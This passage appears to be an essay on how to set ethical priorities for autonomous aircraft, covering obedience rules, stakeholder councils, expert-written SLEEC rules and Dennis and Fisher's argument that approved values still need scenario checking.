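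The main difference from Ethan is Dubot's rule 2, which puts obedience above all property, including the aircraft. Ethan's published policies contain no principle about obeying anybody. Under rule 2, an operator could order the aircraft to crash. Dubot calls this "sacrificability" and thinks a cheap aircraft might sometimes have to crash deliberately to prevent something worse.

Dubot also offers a simpler set of three laws, which reverses the top of the order. The aircraft must first obey authorised people, then avoid endangering people and property, and then behave predictably. He expects the public to accept autonomous flight more readily if a human order can override any other decision. He may be right about public opinion, but the change creates a serious risk, because the aircraft would have to comply if a remote pilot with poor information about the ground ordered it to land in the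 field with people. The change is also hard to reconcile with his own statement that safety is always aviation's highest priority. Since the second law covers people and property together, it would give an aircraft with no radio link no basis for choosing the road over the crowd.

Dubot called his rules a starting point and planned to test them on scenarios. He also foresaw that other airspace users might exploit the rules. A pilot who knew that an unmanned aircraft would always give way to avoid a collision could push in front of it. His remedy was a post-flight examination of the records required by rule 8.

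### People under the flight path

Liao and colleagues consider three sources for a machine's values: regulators, manufacturers and the people who interact with it directly. Charisi and colleagues start with a similar list. Somebody whose garden is under a delivery route belongs to none of these groups, may get nothing from the flights and cannot refuse them. Charisi and colleagues later add society as a whole, which they call "easily overlooked". They want citizens to know enough about a machine's ethics to lobby their representatives, and they think a society that trusts such machines should accept some collective responsibility for those ethics.

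Asking the public directly is difficult. AIN's *EASA Surveys Europeans To Assess Public Acceptance of Urban Air Mobility* (2021) reports a survey of 4,000 people in six European metropolitan areas, more than four-fifths of whom had a "positive initial attitude" to urban air mobility. But people can welcome delivery drones and still object to a policy that would damage their property to save a drone. EASA also planned to follow its survey of professionals with one for the general public, which could ask about such choices.

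Even a well-designed poll could fail the people most at risk. If a delivery service has 20,000 customers, its route passes over 300 other households, and each customer and household gets one vote, those households have about 1.5% of the votes. A majority could rank the aircraft and its parcels above garden sheds, though most of those voters would have no shed under the route.

A regulator could protect the minority by setting a limit that no poll, manufacturer or operator may change, such as a rule that saving the aircraft always ranks below protecting other people's property. Ethan's concrete policies for low fuel and brake failure meet that condition, but its general list does not. The limit would not settle conflicts between bystanders. A walker would want the aircraft to avoid even a small chance of hitting somebody, while a greenhouse owner might not want the greenhouse destroyed to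 spare a walker a one-in-a-million risk.

### A council of stakeholders

Liao and colleagues propose a "moral council" inside the machine, and reject both a majority poll and a fixed rule that one party always prevails. Stakeholders can't be on call for every decision, so each has an avatar, a program that presents arguments on its behalf. If the avatars all agree that an action is ethical, the machine takes it. Otherwise, it compares their arguments.

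One example is a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana where this is illegal. The home can take no action, tell the parents, or tell both the parents and the police. The parents' avatar argues for telling only the parents. The manufacturer's avatar argues for protecting customers' privacy unless the law requires a report. The law's avatar argues for calling the police. The teenager could claim that the drug is medicine, but that argument fails because the home has observed that it is not.

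The two remaining consistent positions are to call the police or to leave it to the parents. The program chooses between them based on the values each promotes. Calling the police promotes legality and health. Leaving it to the parents promotes responsibility, privacy, autonomy, the customer's good and health. In the example, legality is the most important value and health the least.

| How the program compares the values | Legality ranked first | Responsibility ranked first |
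|---|---|---|
| each value on one side needs an equal or better one on the other | call the police | leave it to the parents |
| only the least important value on each side counts | tie | tie |

Liao and colleagues work through the first column, and the second follows from their definitions. The verdict depends on which value comes first and on the method of comparison, so somebody still has to decide the order for the council. Liao and colleagues assume the order is given, and expect certification authorities to supply it when they approve a machine for sale. The regulator therefore faces the original question again, but about values such as legality and privacy instead of landing sites.

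*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a later version of Jiminy that makes less use of precedence. It first checks whether the relations between the arguments resolve the dilemma. If they don't, it combines the stakeholders' norms to see whether their joint expertise does. It applies rules about which stakeholder takes precedence in that context only if both steps fail. This could avoid some needless disputes. For example, if an operator wanted to land on a road and the road authority objected only to blocking an ambulance route, the authority's knowledge of those routes might help find a road acceptable to both. But when every site harms somebody, the precedence rules would often decide, and someone has to write them before take-off.

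A council for the aircraft would also need an avatar to represent people on the ground, unless the law's avatar did so. Liao and colleagues leave open how to treat stakeholders fairly, and note that whoever submits their norms last may gain an advantage from knowing everyone else's. With an aircraft, that would probably be the operator, who configures it after the manufacturer and regulator have finished.

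The council's best feature is that it can explain its decision afterwards. Liao and colleagues argue that a formal proof may satisfy a regulator without explaining anything to ordinary people. Jiminy can report which arguments it accepted and which ones defeated the rest, so the owner of a ruined greenhouse could at least learn the reasons against saving it.

### Experts around a table

People can settle the conflicts before the flight instead of having avatars argue during it. *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes how a group writes SLEEC rules, which have a "when–then–unless" structure. Ethicists, philosophers, lawyers and specialists in the field start from broad principles, such as avoiding harm, and match them to what the machine can do. They draft simple rules, discuss them with stakeholders,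 and add exceptions until they have dealt with every concern and conflict. The rules are meant to express socially recognised values, not the preferences of an individual user.

For *Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements* (2023), Yaman, Cavalcanti and colleagues worked with lawyers and ethicists on rules for a firefighting drone. Under one rule about bystanders, the drone must sound an alarm when its camera starts. If a person is nearby, it must fly home instead, because a loud alarm close to somebody is antisocial. Neither duty applies above 35°C, because the heat suggests a fire, and fighting a fire matters more than a bystander's privacy.

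The rule does not quite express that order of priorities, which few people would dispute. The drone measures air temperature, so on a 36°C summer afternoon it could film bystanders even if there were no fire. A lawyer or a bystander could approve the principle without noticing this.

The process also exposes conflicts between rules, which software can find but people have to settle. One rule forbids the drone to fly home for five minutes after sounding its alarm, perhaps to keep the noise away from operators at the base. Another requires it to fly home when its battery is critically low. *Firefighter Scenario*, the published notes on the case from Italy's Gran Sasso Science Institute, marks the two rules as conflicting, and the demonstration program runs without the five-minute rule. That is surely the better choice, since a drone that waited might crash.

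For Ethan, a group like this could agree on ranks instead of exceptions. The discussion would probably produce a better order than the researchers could alone, and a record of the reasons for it. The people under the flight path would still depend on the experts to imagine their concerns, unless the group included some of them.

### Why a signature is not enough

If Dennis and Fisher are right, the aircraft would still need checking even if everyone with a stake in it agreed on an order of principles. They reject some researchers' argument that a machine built from values its stakeholders have approved is correct by construction. Their counterexample is the smart home that would not evacuate people from a fire at night.

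The home's values looked harmless: 10 for people's safety and −1 for having the lights on. Dennis and Fisher's program turns the doctrine of double effect into five conditions:

1. The action must not be bad in itself.
2. None of its intended consequences may be bad.
3. At least one intended consequence must be good.
4. No bad consequence may be the means to a good one.
5. The good consequences must outweigh the bad ones.

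The home can turn on the lights, tell people to leave, do both or do neither. At night, every option breaks at least one condition:

| What the home does | Result | Total value | A condition it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | people stay in danger | 0 | 5 |
| lights only | people can see but stay inside | −1 | 5 |
| evacuation only | people cannot see their way out | 0 | 5 |
| both | people get out safely | 9 | 4 |

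To test condition 4, the program checks whether people would still be safe in the same situation with the lights off. They would not, so the lights count as the means of saving them. Somebody who approved the two numbers and the doctrine would have approved this result without knowing it. They would not have come across the problem if they had pictured a fire in daylight, when people can see without the lights.

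Dennis and Fisher now favour making the electricity a later consequence of the lights, but that repair would not be enough in the simplified example they print. The intended consequences are that the lights are on and that people leave the house, but the value of 10 is assigned to people being safe, which is not on the list. If leaving has no value of its own, the evacuation still breaks condition 3. The designers would also have to list safety as an intended consequence. Even a reader who had spotted the first fault could easily miss the second and approve the repaired version.

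Explaining the values more clearly would help only up to a point. In their 2021 paper on Juno, the smart home's software, Dennis and colleagues report that users found it difficult to specify the goals of each action. The researchers changed the program to infer these from a shorter list of goals for the whole system. This made the users' task easier but left more of the inference to the program.

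Ethan's ranks are much simpler than the home's conditions, but they can also surprise people. Someone who signed "people come before objects" would probably not realise that they had agreed to let the aircraft land among fifty people instead of one to avoid damaging a fence.

Dennis and Fisher propose to remedy this by also checking specific scenarios, as they did with the aircraft's landing sites. Anybody who lives in the house can judge a rule such as "Always evacuate people if there is a fire", because it mentions neither utilities nor the doctrine of double effect. A model checker can then test the approved values against that rule.

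The people who approve the ranks could write these scenarios before they see what the agent would do. A farmer might choose between landing in a pond and landing on a greenhouse, and a parent between a playing field and a railway line. If their answers agreed with each other but not with the agent's choice, the ranks would need correcting. The farmer's scenario would have revealed the conflict over whether the aircraft or other people's property comes first. If the farmer and the parent disagreed, the checker would have no agreed answer to test against, and whoever had the final say over the policy would have to choose and explain the choice to both.
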